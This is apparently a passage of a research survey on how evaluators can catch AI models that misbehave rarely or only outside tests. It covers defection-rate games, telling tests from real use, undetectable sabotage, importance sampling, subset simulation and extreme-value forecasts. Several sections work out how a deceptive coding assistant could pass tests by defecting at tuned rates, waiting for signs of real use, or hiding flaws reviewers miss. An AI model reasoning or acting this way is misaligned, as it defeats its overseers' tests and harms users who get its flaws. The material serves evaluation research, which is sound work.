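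A model needs to get only a little out of being released to choose the zero rate in the last row. This is limited reassurance, because the model would still insert flaws if its behaviour in tests could follow a different rule. The company also cannot measure u or infer it from a clean run.

More importantly, u is the value of an ordinary task relative to a flaw, and the result assumes that every flaw is worth the same to the model. If one task in deployment offered the model something worth a million ordinary tasks, such as access to a government network, u for that task would be a millionth, and 1,000 tests would be far too few to deter it. The result also assumes that rejection leaves the model with nothing. Chen and colleagues note that a model may be less restrained if it expects the company to try another model with similar preferences after rejecting it.

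### When inputs reveal where they come from

Real models can behave differently on different tasks. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the game to several test scenarios and several rounds of use. They observe that a model might never defect in one scenario because it could get a chance to defect in another.

Password tasks made up 0.2% of the company's tests and, in one of the earlier cases, 2% of customers' tasks. A model with u = 0 that knew these figures would gain by defecting only on password tasks, because they are ten times as common in use as in tests. Its best overall rate in tests is still 1/1,001, so it would defect on half of the password tasks. It would still have a 37% chance of passing, but customers would receive 100 flaws instead of ten. If password tasks made up only one test in 10,000, it would defect on all of them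 and pass 90% of the time.

Some inputs may settle the question completely. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, and b the share of real tasks that it recognises as real. It should comply on every recognised test and defect on every recognised real task. For the remaining, unclear inputs, Chen and colleagues derive a formula that, for u = 0, gives the defection rate

[1/(1 − a) − nb/(1 − b)] / (n + 1)

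with values below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1.

| Tests recognised (a) | Real tasks recognised (b) | Defection rate on unclear inputs | Chance of passing | Expected flaws if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 99% | 0 | 10% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 100% | 90% | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 61% | 10 |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 100% | 100 |

*(1,000 tests and 10,000 uses.)*

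In the last row, the model does best by waiting for tasks it knows to be real. It will meet about 100 of these, so it complies on everything else and never fails a test. If no test is recognisable, waiting becomes its best strategy once b is at least 1/(n + 1). Adding more tests after that achieves nothing, and adding enough to reach that threshold can lower the chance of catching the model. With b at 1%, a company running 50 tests would catch this model 39% of the time, because waiting would not yet be its best strategy, but a company running 99 or more would never catch it. The tests still make the model comply on about 9,900 of the 10,000 tasks, but passing all of them provides no information about whether it is misaligned.

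The opposite happens when most tests are recognisable and real tasks are not. An unclear input is then probably real, so the model is willing to defect on it. In the row with 99.99%, it defects on every unclear input, and the company catches it only if at least one of its 1,000 tests is unclear. Running 10,000 tests would raise the chance of catching the model from about 10% to 63%.

Designers can therefore work on two quantities, a and b. Making tests more realistic lowers a. In the table, reducing a from 99% to zero cuts the flaws after release from 1,000 to ten, whereas running ten times as many tests would cut them only to about 100. But more realistic tests don't help against a model that misbehaves only when there are unmistakable signs of real use. Against such a model, designers have to lower b, by including the same signs in tests or removing them from real use.

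The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* suggests that a model needs no proof that a task is real, because it can estimate what faking the situation would have cost and whether any tester would have paid that much. A question about a hypothetical nuclear arsenal takes a minute to write, so the model should assume that it is a test. An intelligence operation with open internet access, or months of work among an AI company's internal data, would be extremely expensive to fake, and a defection in either situation could do great harm. *The Argument*, an essay on the same website, adds that current dates, live responses from other systems and detailed knowledge of a project all reveal real use, and that the model needs this information to do its job.

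Hiding information only during tests backfires. If the assistant has internet access in use but never in tests, it can treat that access as its signal to misbehave. Restricting information equally in both settings avoids this but makes the product worse. For example, a company could reduce a deployed camera's resolution to what its testers can fake.

The essay on costs presents tests built from real work as the most promising option. An AI company can use its own projects to test whether a model would sabotage research, whereas an outsider would have to invent projects. But a test must be cut off from real consequences, and the model may notice this. For example, a model asked to help with a grant proposal might see that the deadline has passed. If the model couldn't tell tests from real use, the company could run k tests before every use. A model that defected at a small constant rate would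 then be k times as likely to defect first in a test as in real use.

Testing can work even if signs of real use are rare in tests. Chen and colleagues prove that if everything the model could observe also appears in tests at some minimum rate, a company that runs enough tests will almost certainly catch a model that would rather be rejected than comply. The company must run enough tests for even a rare sign to appear many times.

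### Harm that looks like good work

The company's rule also assumes that its grader recognises every flaw. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, pretending, in which the model does whatever best serves its aims without any risk of detection. For the coding assistant, this might mean inserting a weakness that reviewers would miss or attribute to ordinary carelessness. The payoff from pretending, v, lies between those from complying and defecting.

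A misaligned model would then never truly comply, because pretending looks the same to the grader and gains the model more. In the formula for the best rate, v replaces u, so if v is at least 1/(n + 1), the model never risks an open defection either. Suppose an undetectable weakness is worth a tenth as much to the model as an obvious flaw. The model passes all 1,000 tests and then gains as much from 10,000 uses as it would from 1,000 obvious flaws. Extra tests do not reduce this gain, because none of the model's actions can fail one.

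A model has more room to pretend when its work is hard to check. Chen and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which are easy to check, with long-term planning, which is not. People may be unable to tell whether a hundred-page business strategy quietly increases the model's own influence. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economics paper, offers an alternative to testing an AI whose alignment is unknown. It analyzes how to restrict the AI's information and discretion so that it can do only limited damage even if it is hostile.

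### Would a real model play this way?

A model may not have a stable goal that would lead it to choose a particular rate. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides errors into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, which is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. If variance dominates, failures will look more like industrial accidents than like a strategy, and there would be no reason to expect p to be close to 1/(n + 1). The ceiling of 0.37N/n would still apply, because it holds for any constant rate. Selection would also still be a danger, because a company that keeps only the versions that pass every test favours those whose failures happen to occur outside the tests.

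Copies of the model might also fail to coordinate on a rate. Each copy handles one task and cannot consult the others, yet the best rate depends on what all of them do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses focal points, options that stand out enough for separate players to settle on them without communicating. Coordination is easier for copies of one model than for separate players, since the copies run the same network and will tend to reason alike. They also don't all need the same rate. If half of them never defected and the rest did so at 0.2%, the company would have the same 37% chance of a clean run.

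Copies that reason only about their own action could still settle on always defecting, and the model would then fail its first test. Tewolde and colleagues study strategies in which no single decision can be improved while all the others stay fixed. In the evaluation game with 1,000 tests and u = 0, two defection rates meet this standard, 1/1,001 and 1. A rate of 1 qualifies because if every other copy always defects, the model will be rejected whatever this copy does, so this copy has nothing to gain by complying.

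A model also has to guess how many tests there will be. With 1,000 tests, small errors reduce the expected number of flaws only modestly, from 3.7 to 2.7 if the rate is twice the optimum and to 3.0 if it is half the optimum. Large errors are much worse when the rate is too high. A rate ten times too low still yields 0.9 flaws on average, whereas a rate ten times too high is the 1% of the naive argument, and the company would almost certainly catch the model. A model that was unsure of the number of tests should therefore choose a low rate, which would raise the chance of a clean run above 37%.

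Finally, the model must be able to keep to the rate it has chosen. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that leading models can do this to some extent when instructed to. A model that is bad at randomising could instead rely on variation in its inputs, as the concentrated assistant does, by always defecting on tasks with some harmless detail that appears in about one in a thousand tasks.

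## Can a rate too small to count be measured by reweighted sampling?

A company that suspects which inputs make its assistant fail can test those inputs more often than they occur in use. It will then see failures far more often too, but it can correct for this if it knows how heavily it oversampled those inputs. This technique, importance sampling, can measure rates far below 1/n with n samples. It works well if the suspicion is right, but the estimate can be precise and still wrong if the company has missed other inputs that cause failures.

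### Counting each failure at a discount

Let P be the test distribution, and let Q be a proposal distribution, which the tester chooses so that failures are common. The tester draws n inputs from Q and runs the model once on each. A failure on input x then counts as the weight

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

If Q produces an input 5,000 times as often as P does, a failure on that input counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is the sum of these weights over all the failures, divided by n. Its expected value is

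Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · p(x) = Σ P(x) · p(x) = p

Q cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole exercise equals the true rate. This holds as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the model can fail.

The choice of Q does affect the variance of the estimate, which is

(1/n) · [Σ P(x)² · p(x)/Q(x) − p²]

The sum is large if Q rarely draws inputs that account for many of the real failures. It is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √p(x). If every input either always fails or never does, this ideal Q draws only failing inputs, in their natural proportions. Every draw then carries the same weight, p, so the variance is zero. Nobody can build the ideal Q without already knowing the answer, so practical methods try to approximate it.

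Suppose the company suspects one category of task, which makes up one in 10,000 inputs. The assistant fails on half of these tasks and on nothing else, so p = 0.00005. The company runs 1,000 tests, 500 from the category and 500 from everything else. Each failure in the category gets the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of the 500 tests fail, and the estimate is

250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005

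The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 4.5% of its value, because its only uncertain part is a 50% failure rate measured on 500 samples. Plain sampling would need 10 million tests to be equally precise, by the formula 1/(p r²), where p is the rate being estimated and r is the standard error as a fraction of that rate.

The company also has to know how common the category is. If it assumes a share of one in 10,000 and the true share is one in 5,000, its estimate will be half what it should be. Measuring the share to within 5% requires sorting about 4 million inputs, although a classifier that uses little compute can do this without running the assistant.

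### When the trigger lies elsewhere

Now suppose there is a second, equally rare kind of task that nobody suspects, and the assistant fails on it every time. The true rate is then 0.00015. There is a 95% chance that the 500 tests from outside the category include none of these tasks, in which case the company reports a rate of 0.00005, give or take 4.5%, which is a third of the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, one unexpected failure appears with a weight of about 2. This adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 14 times the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates still average to the true rate, but almost none of them are close to it.

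The standard error does not account for failures the tests missed, because the company calculates it from the failures it has seen. An upper bound does allow for them. By the rule of three, 500 clean tests outside the category are compatible with a failure rate there of up to 0.6%, which is 120 times the estimate. If the company had drawn all 1,000 tests from the ordinary distribution and seen no failures, its bound would have been 0.3%. Concentrating on the suspect category reduced the number of tests needed for the estimate by a factor of thousands, but it doubled the upper bound. For a release decision that depends on the bound, importance sampling can supplement plain sampling but cannot replace it.

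A partial safeguard is defensive sampling, in which the tester draws a fixed share λ of the samples from P itself. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so a single unexpected failure cannot count as thousands. However, such a failure is still no more likely to appear than it would be if every sample came from P.

### Making harmful outputs more likely

The scattered assistant fails with the same small probability on every task, so testers can't make its failures more frequent by choosing different inputs. To see more failures, they have to change how they sample the model's outputs.

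In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often a single output misses harmful behaviour that repeated sampling finds. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with publicly available weights, without jailbreaks. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

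The grader, itself a language model, may account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag on 63% of the requests. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the grader errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues take their samples from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more. They record the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, makes harmful answers more common. The steered copy serves as the proposal distribution. If P now stands for the original model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it, and Q for the steered copy's,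 a harmful answer y gets the weight

w(y) = [P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] · [P(y₂)/Q(y₂)] · [P(y₃)/Q(y₃)] · …

Small differences between the two models accumulate in this product. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the logarithm of the whole weight is roughly normal. The uneven weights then multiply the number of samples needed by about 2.7 for a 100-token answer and by about 22,000 for a 1,000-token answer. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that every later ratio equals 1. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by testing combinations on a tenth of the requests.

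The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The brute-force rates used for comparison are rough, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹², have no independent support.

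Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording but 19% for one paraphrase. So even a precise rate for one prompt is a poor guide to how often customers will see the behaviour. The method has so far covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

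Testers can miss a kind of flaw they don't suspect, just as they can miss a trigger they don't suspect. Suppose the company steers its coding assistant towards careless mistakes, such as failing to check user input. If the flaws the assistant would insert deliberately are weak random-number generators, the steered copy may hardly ever write one, and the estimate will cover only the careless mistakes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

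Yang and colleagues train their proposal instead of steering it. They adjust the weights of a copy of the original model to make the event more common, and penalise changes that take the copy too far from the original. The strength of the penalty varies with how uneven the importance weights are. Training requires a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to the event, but no examples of the event itself, which are hard to obtain when it almost never happens.

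They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they had established separately. The rarest had a probability of one in a billion. The method improved most on plain sampling when the event was the presence of particular tokens in the text. For such events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient, counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events that rare were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is modest precision but enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion.

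Two other approaches avoid building an altered model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from a finished text, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. Their algorithm then accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that favour texts scoring higher on some measure, and reweighting afterwards removes the bias. They applied it to TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and searched for text with an unusually high reading age. The algorithm found texts well beyond the range of 4 million ordinary samples. Many were nonsense, including a rhinoceros story that broke down into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times.

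Dorman and colleagues point out that this requires a measure that varies smoothly, so a property that is absent from nearly all text needs a substitute measure. When Yang and colleagues ran the algorithm on events with known probabilities, it produced no examples of any event rarer than about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also draw every sample from the original model, but periodically shift computation towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the event.

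### Learning which inputs fail

Reweighted sampling does not help with the concentrated assistant, which always fails on one task in a thousand and never on the rest. Reweighting outputs cannot reveal a failure on a task where the assistant never fails, so the tester has to find the tasks on which it fails.

Kim and colleagues did this for their school mathematics problems with the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal distribution from the failures it encounters. Each problem is a template with blanks for names and numbers. The method works as follows:

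1. Fill the blanks at random, with every value equally likely, and run the model.
2. Keep the problems that the model got wrong, and weight each by P/Q.
3. For each blank, make the values that appear in these failures more likely.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix the result with the original distribution and use it for importance sampling.

This procedure approximates a proposal distribution proportional to P(x) · p(x), which is the best possible proposal when each input either always or never produces a failure.

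The savings ranged from nothing to 156-fold. The largest came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem in which it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Every other combination of model and problem gave a saving of less than 18-fold. The saving was only about fivefold even on the juggling problem, where one fraction appeared in most of the failures.

The 156-fold saving also depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers. On the same problem, the saving was about 6% with a vote over four answers, which lets through more of the scattered errors that this method cannot exploit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on single answers, which are what most users receive.

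The method learns from the failures it samples, so a round without any leaves the proposal unchanged. Kim and colleagues used up to 100,000 problems per round and left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. If a model failed once in a billion problems, ten rounds of that size would have a 0.1% chance of including a failure. The method reduces the number of samples needed to measure a rate once failures have begun to appear, but it does little to help find the first one.

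The template also limits what the method can discover. If the coding assistant inserts flaws only when the date in the prompt is after its release, and the template has no blank for the date, the method cannot find the trigger. The method may also use its samples inefficiently when two blanks matter only in combination, because it adjusts each blank separately.

### Approaching the failure in steps

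Some failures come in degrees, and a tester can use the milder ones as stepping stones. Subset simulation, a method from engineering, defines a series of events F₁, F₂, …, F_m, each contained in the one before, with the last being the failure itself. The probability of the failure is then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_{m−1})

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this in a tool called RARETRAP, which estimates how often short random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses.

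In one run, the failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They took the 100 prompts behind those responses, changed them slightly at random, and accepted a change only if the new response was also at least 878 tokens long. This gave them a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of that set reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next reached 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

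0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The whole run took 3,700 responses. The same number of plain samples would include about one response of 20,000 tokens. If the samples within each set were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 17%, and plain sampling would need around 100,000 responses to match it. That would be a 28-fold reduction in responses, but the true reduction is smaller because each prompt resembles the one it came from. The advantage grows for rarer events, because each further factor of ten in rarity adds one step of 900 responses, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many responses in total.

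The tool needs no access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor could use it through an ordinary paid connection. But the estimate depends on the artificial prompts, which RARETRAP makes by using the vocabulary of a second, smaller model to turn random numbers into 40-token strings. Replacing one small model with another changed Qwen3.8-27B's rate of repetitive responses from 5% to 0.09%. The paper says that its rates can be used to compare models on the same prompts but do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. The two methods agreed in the four settings where the researchers also ran plain sampling, and the paper claims accuracy only within the range of rates those comparisons cover.

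The larger difficulty for rare misconduct is that the simulation needs intermediate steps. A response can be somewhat too long, but if a model misbehaves only when it sees a password, its response to a nearly correct password is as harmless as any other, so scoring responses can't guide the simulation towards the password. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score with one learned from a network's internal representations. Its error in estimating how often a network misreads handwritten digits was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of the conventional method. On jailbreaks, its estimates differed by an average of 2.6% from reference values obtained by sampling, but those reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. A learned score can supply the missing steps only if the network represents inputs near a trigger differently from other harmless inputs.

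### Measuring one output in a billion

Research on estimating such rates in language models started with much simpler failures. Wu and Hilton studied models with one, two and four layers, and defined a failure as the model choosing one particular token as the next one. For each of eight kinds of random input, they selected 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 model runs, far too few to measure such probabilities by plain sampling.

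Two of their methods were importance samplers that used gradients, which indicate how the target token's score would change if the input changed slightly. The simpler one adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can exploit combinations of tokens, for example when a model gives the target a higher score only if the last two input tokens match.

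The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal activity and can give an estimate even if the model never produces the target token. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would close. The other, called quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It pairs the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, which turns tens of thousands of runs into billions of artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

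Both importance samplers did better than the decomposition, which in turn did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number every time. Adjusting positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones.

These results make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone testing a real model would not have. The correction also replaced estimates of zero, which their scoring rule could not handle. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) introduced a scoring rule that can handle zeros and pointed out that the importance samplers often return zero for the rarest tokens.

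They also applied a method closely related to subset simulation to the network's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, this method did better than the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, the decomposition could do better because its estimates tend to be too high, an error that a company deciding on a release would usually prefer.

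| Method | What it varies | Access needed | Smallest rate tested | Saving over plain sampling | What the tester must have beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues: steered model | Outputs | Weights | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20-fold | Examples of the behaviour |
| Yang and colleagues: retrained model | Outputs | Weights | 10⁻⁹ | Over 800-fold for particular tokens, below 10⁻⁷ | A smooth score that leads to the event |
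| Dorman and colleagues: rewritten endings | Outputs | Ability to restart the model mid-text | About 10⁻⁵ where the true rate was known | No single figure | A smooth score |
| Kim and colleagues: cross-entropy method | Inputs | Queries only | About 10⁻⁴ | None to 156-fold | A template that includes the trigger, and some early failures |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*: subset simulation | Inputs | Queries only | About 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Below 28-fold in the example above | A score with intermediate levels |
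| Wu and Hilton: importance samplers | Inputs | Weights | 10⁻⁹ | No single figure | The exact output token, and the probability of every input |
| Wu and Hilton: activity-based estimates | Inputs | Weights | 10⁻⁹ | No single figure, but less accurate | The exact output token |

The methods that estimated rates as low as one in a billion did so on small models, for events that a computer can check exactly. None of these studies measured deliberate misconduct. The two methods that only need to query the model have been tested on rates of around one in 10,000, which a developer could also measure by plain sampling if each run took little compute.

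### Could a deceptive model's mistakes show up in an estimate?

Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure, but it may still be possible to estimate the failure's probability well. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the scrambling as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash's probability.

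The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the theory group where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to apply the same idea to models that hide bad intentions. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical engineering assistant that would build a doomsday device given a real opportunity, but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. However good the assistant is at recognising tests, it will occasionally make a mistake. Suppose it mistakes one test in a billion for a real opportunity and acts on it. A million tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. For a harmless assistant, the probability of such an act would be far lower than one in a billion, because a catastrophic plan is too complicated to produce by accident. A very rough estimate of this probability could therefore be enough to tell the two assistants apart, even if nobody ever found an input on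 which the deceptive one acts.

Such an estimate would have to come from the network's structure. In ARC's illustration, a detector classifies an action as catastrophic only if 20 features are all unusually strong. If each feature is strong on one input in a hundred, and the features are independent, all 20 coincide with probability

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

No sampling could reveal an event that rare. But the calculated probability depends almost entirely on assuming that the 20 features are independent. If they always appeared together, it would be one in a hundred.

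ARC's first proposal was to approximate the distribution of the network's activity one layer at a time, and the essay explains why this can go wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two agree. They always do, but an estimator that keeps only a rough summary of each layer would treat the answers as independent coin tosses and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

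The essay also identifies problems that a perfect estimator would not solve. The test distribution has to give some probability to the model's trigger, which may be impossible if the trigger is something like the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. The detector must also have some chance of recognising every catastrophic action, or the model can choose one that the detector always misses. Finally, the detector may mistake some harmless actions for catastrophic ones, and if these actions are more common than the deceptive model's mistakes, the two assistants will look alike.

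The argument is also weaker against a model that misbehaves only when its input contains unmistakable signs of real use, because such a model misbehaves in a test only if the test contains those signs by accident.

When ARC published the essay, its methods had not beaten importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton's experiments gave the same result. According to a summary of a talk by Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights. Its work there rests on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

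The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents Wu and colleagues' work on random networks as the first major result of this approach. They suggest that the approach could eventually make training more efficient when rare events account for most of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the longer-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that only exploit the estimator's errors. The plan therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate during such training, and ARC has not yet shown one that works on a trained language model.

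## Can rare failures be forecast from milder ones?

Reweighted sampling makes a rare failure happen often so that it can be measured, while extrapolation tries to estimate the failure's frequency from milder cases. A tester measures how close the model comes to failing on ordinary inputs, works out how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more serious, and assumes that the pattern continues past the worst case in the tests. Hydrologists do the same when they estimate a thousand-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Extrapolation is attractive for dangerous behaviour because, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out, deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

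### The shape of a tail

The statistics behind such forecasts is called extreme value theory. Its most useful result here is that most familiar distributions look alike far enough out. Above a high threshold u, the chance of exceeding a level x is roughly

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ measures how spread out the extremes are, and γ gives the shape of the tail. When γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), so equal steps up in x cut the remaining share by the same factor. A positive γ means a heavier tail, and a negative γ means x has a maximum.

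Small differences in γ greatly change forecasts far above the threshold. The level exceeded a hundred times less often than the threshold lies 4.6σ above it if γ is 0, 7.6σ if γ is 0.2, and 3.0σ if γ is −0.2. A tester can hardly tell these cases apart from a few observations just over the threshold. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, stress that a region without data provides no information, so any guarantee about it needs an extra assumption. Lowering the threshold gives the tester more observations to fit, but they come from a part of the distribution where the formula is less accurate.

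### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

A single output from the coding assistant either contains a flaw or doesn't, so a clean run offers nothing to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues get round this by using the elicitation probability, which can differ between two prompts even if every output so far has been harmless. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
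2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Rank the scores, and treat the i-th highest as one that a share S = i/(m + 1) of all prompts would exceed.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Set S to 1/n, solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Step 2 maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so even a very long extrapolation cannot give a probability above 1. Step 4 assumes that γ is zero for the scores. Jones and colleagues do not prove this, but motivate it by analogy with language model training, where the loss, which is the negative logarithm of a probability, falls as a power of the amount of training. Taking the worst of n prompts is also a form of optimisation, though a crude one.

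Suppose the company measures 1,000 tasks, and the fitted line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Share of tasks at least this bad | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Fitted |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Fitted |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

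Each tenfold step adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. Averaging p over the whole curve gives a defection rate of about 1.3 in a million, so the company should expect roughly one flaw in a million uses. About nine tenths of that risk comes from tasks rarer than one in 1,000, and a test set of this size would include few of them, if any. Running each of the 1,000 tasks once would almost certainly have revealed no flaws.

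The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The experimenters computed how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to reply with one particular incriminating sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Many of the probabilities were so small that a factor of 50 made no practical difference.

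Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. In nearly the same case, forecasting from 1,000 prompts to 90,000, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude. These figures can both hold only if the other 14% of forecasts missed by a factor of hundreds on average. Nothing in a single forecast shows whether it is one of these large misses.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all uses, for up to 500,000 uses. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. None of their extrapolations went beyond three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer one would have meant measuring millions of prompts. They expect the method to work at larger scales but have not tested it there.

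Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence takes a single pass through the network, but it misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average forecast error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no new prompt would be worse than the worst one tested. However, these probabilities were much larger and the extrapolations shorter, at most a hundredfold. Very small probabilities require too many samples to measure this way. Importance sampling could estimate them, and Angell and colleagues have since used their reweighted estimates in an extreme-value forecast for unseen wordings.

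The experiment closest to defection used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. According to the paper, answers to such questions may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended tasks.

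### Why the forecast is usually too high and sometimes far too low

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues fell below the truth in only 34% of the misuse cases and 24% of the cases with single multiple-choice questions. Schwarzer and Niekum explain this tendency by splitting the error, meaning the forecast score minus the highest score that really occurs, into three parts:

error ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

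The rank term comes from step 3, which assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of one in 1,001. That is correct on average for the share of tasks that would score higher, but the line is fitted to the logarithm of that share, and on a log scale the top score is typically rarer than its assigned value. The fitted scores therefore rise too steeply with rarity, and the forecast is too high. If the true probability for the one-in-100,000 task were 1.7%, as in the table, the average forecast score over many sets of 1,000 tasks would correspond to about 6%. A different rule for assigning rarities in step 3 would remove this bias, but not the scatter, which depends on which prompts happened to be in the test set.

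The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

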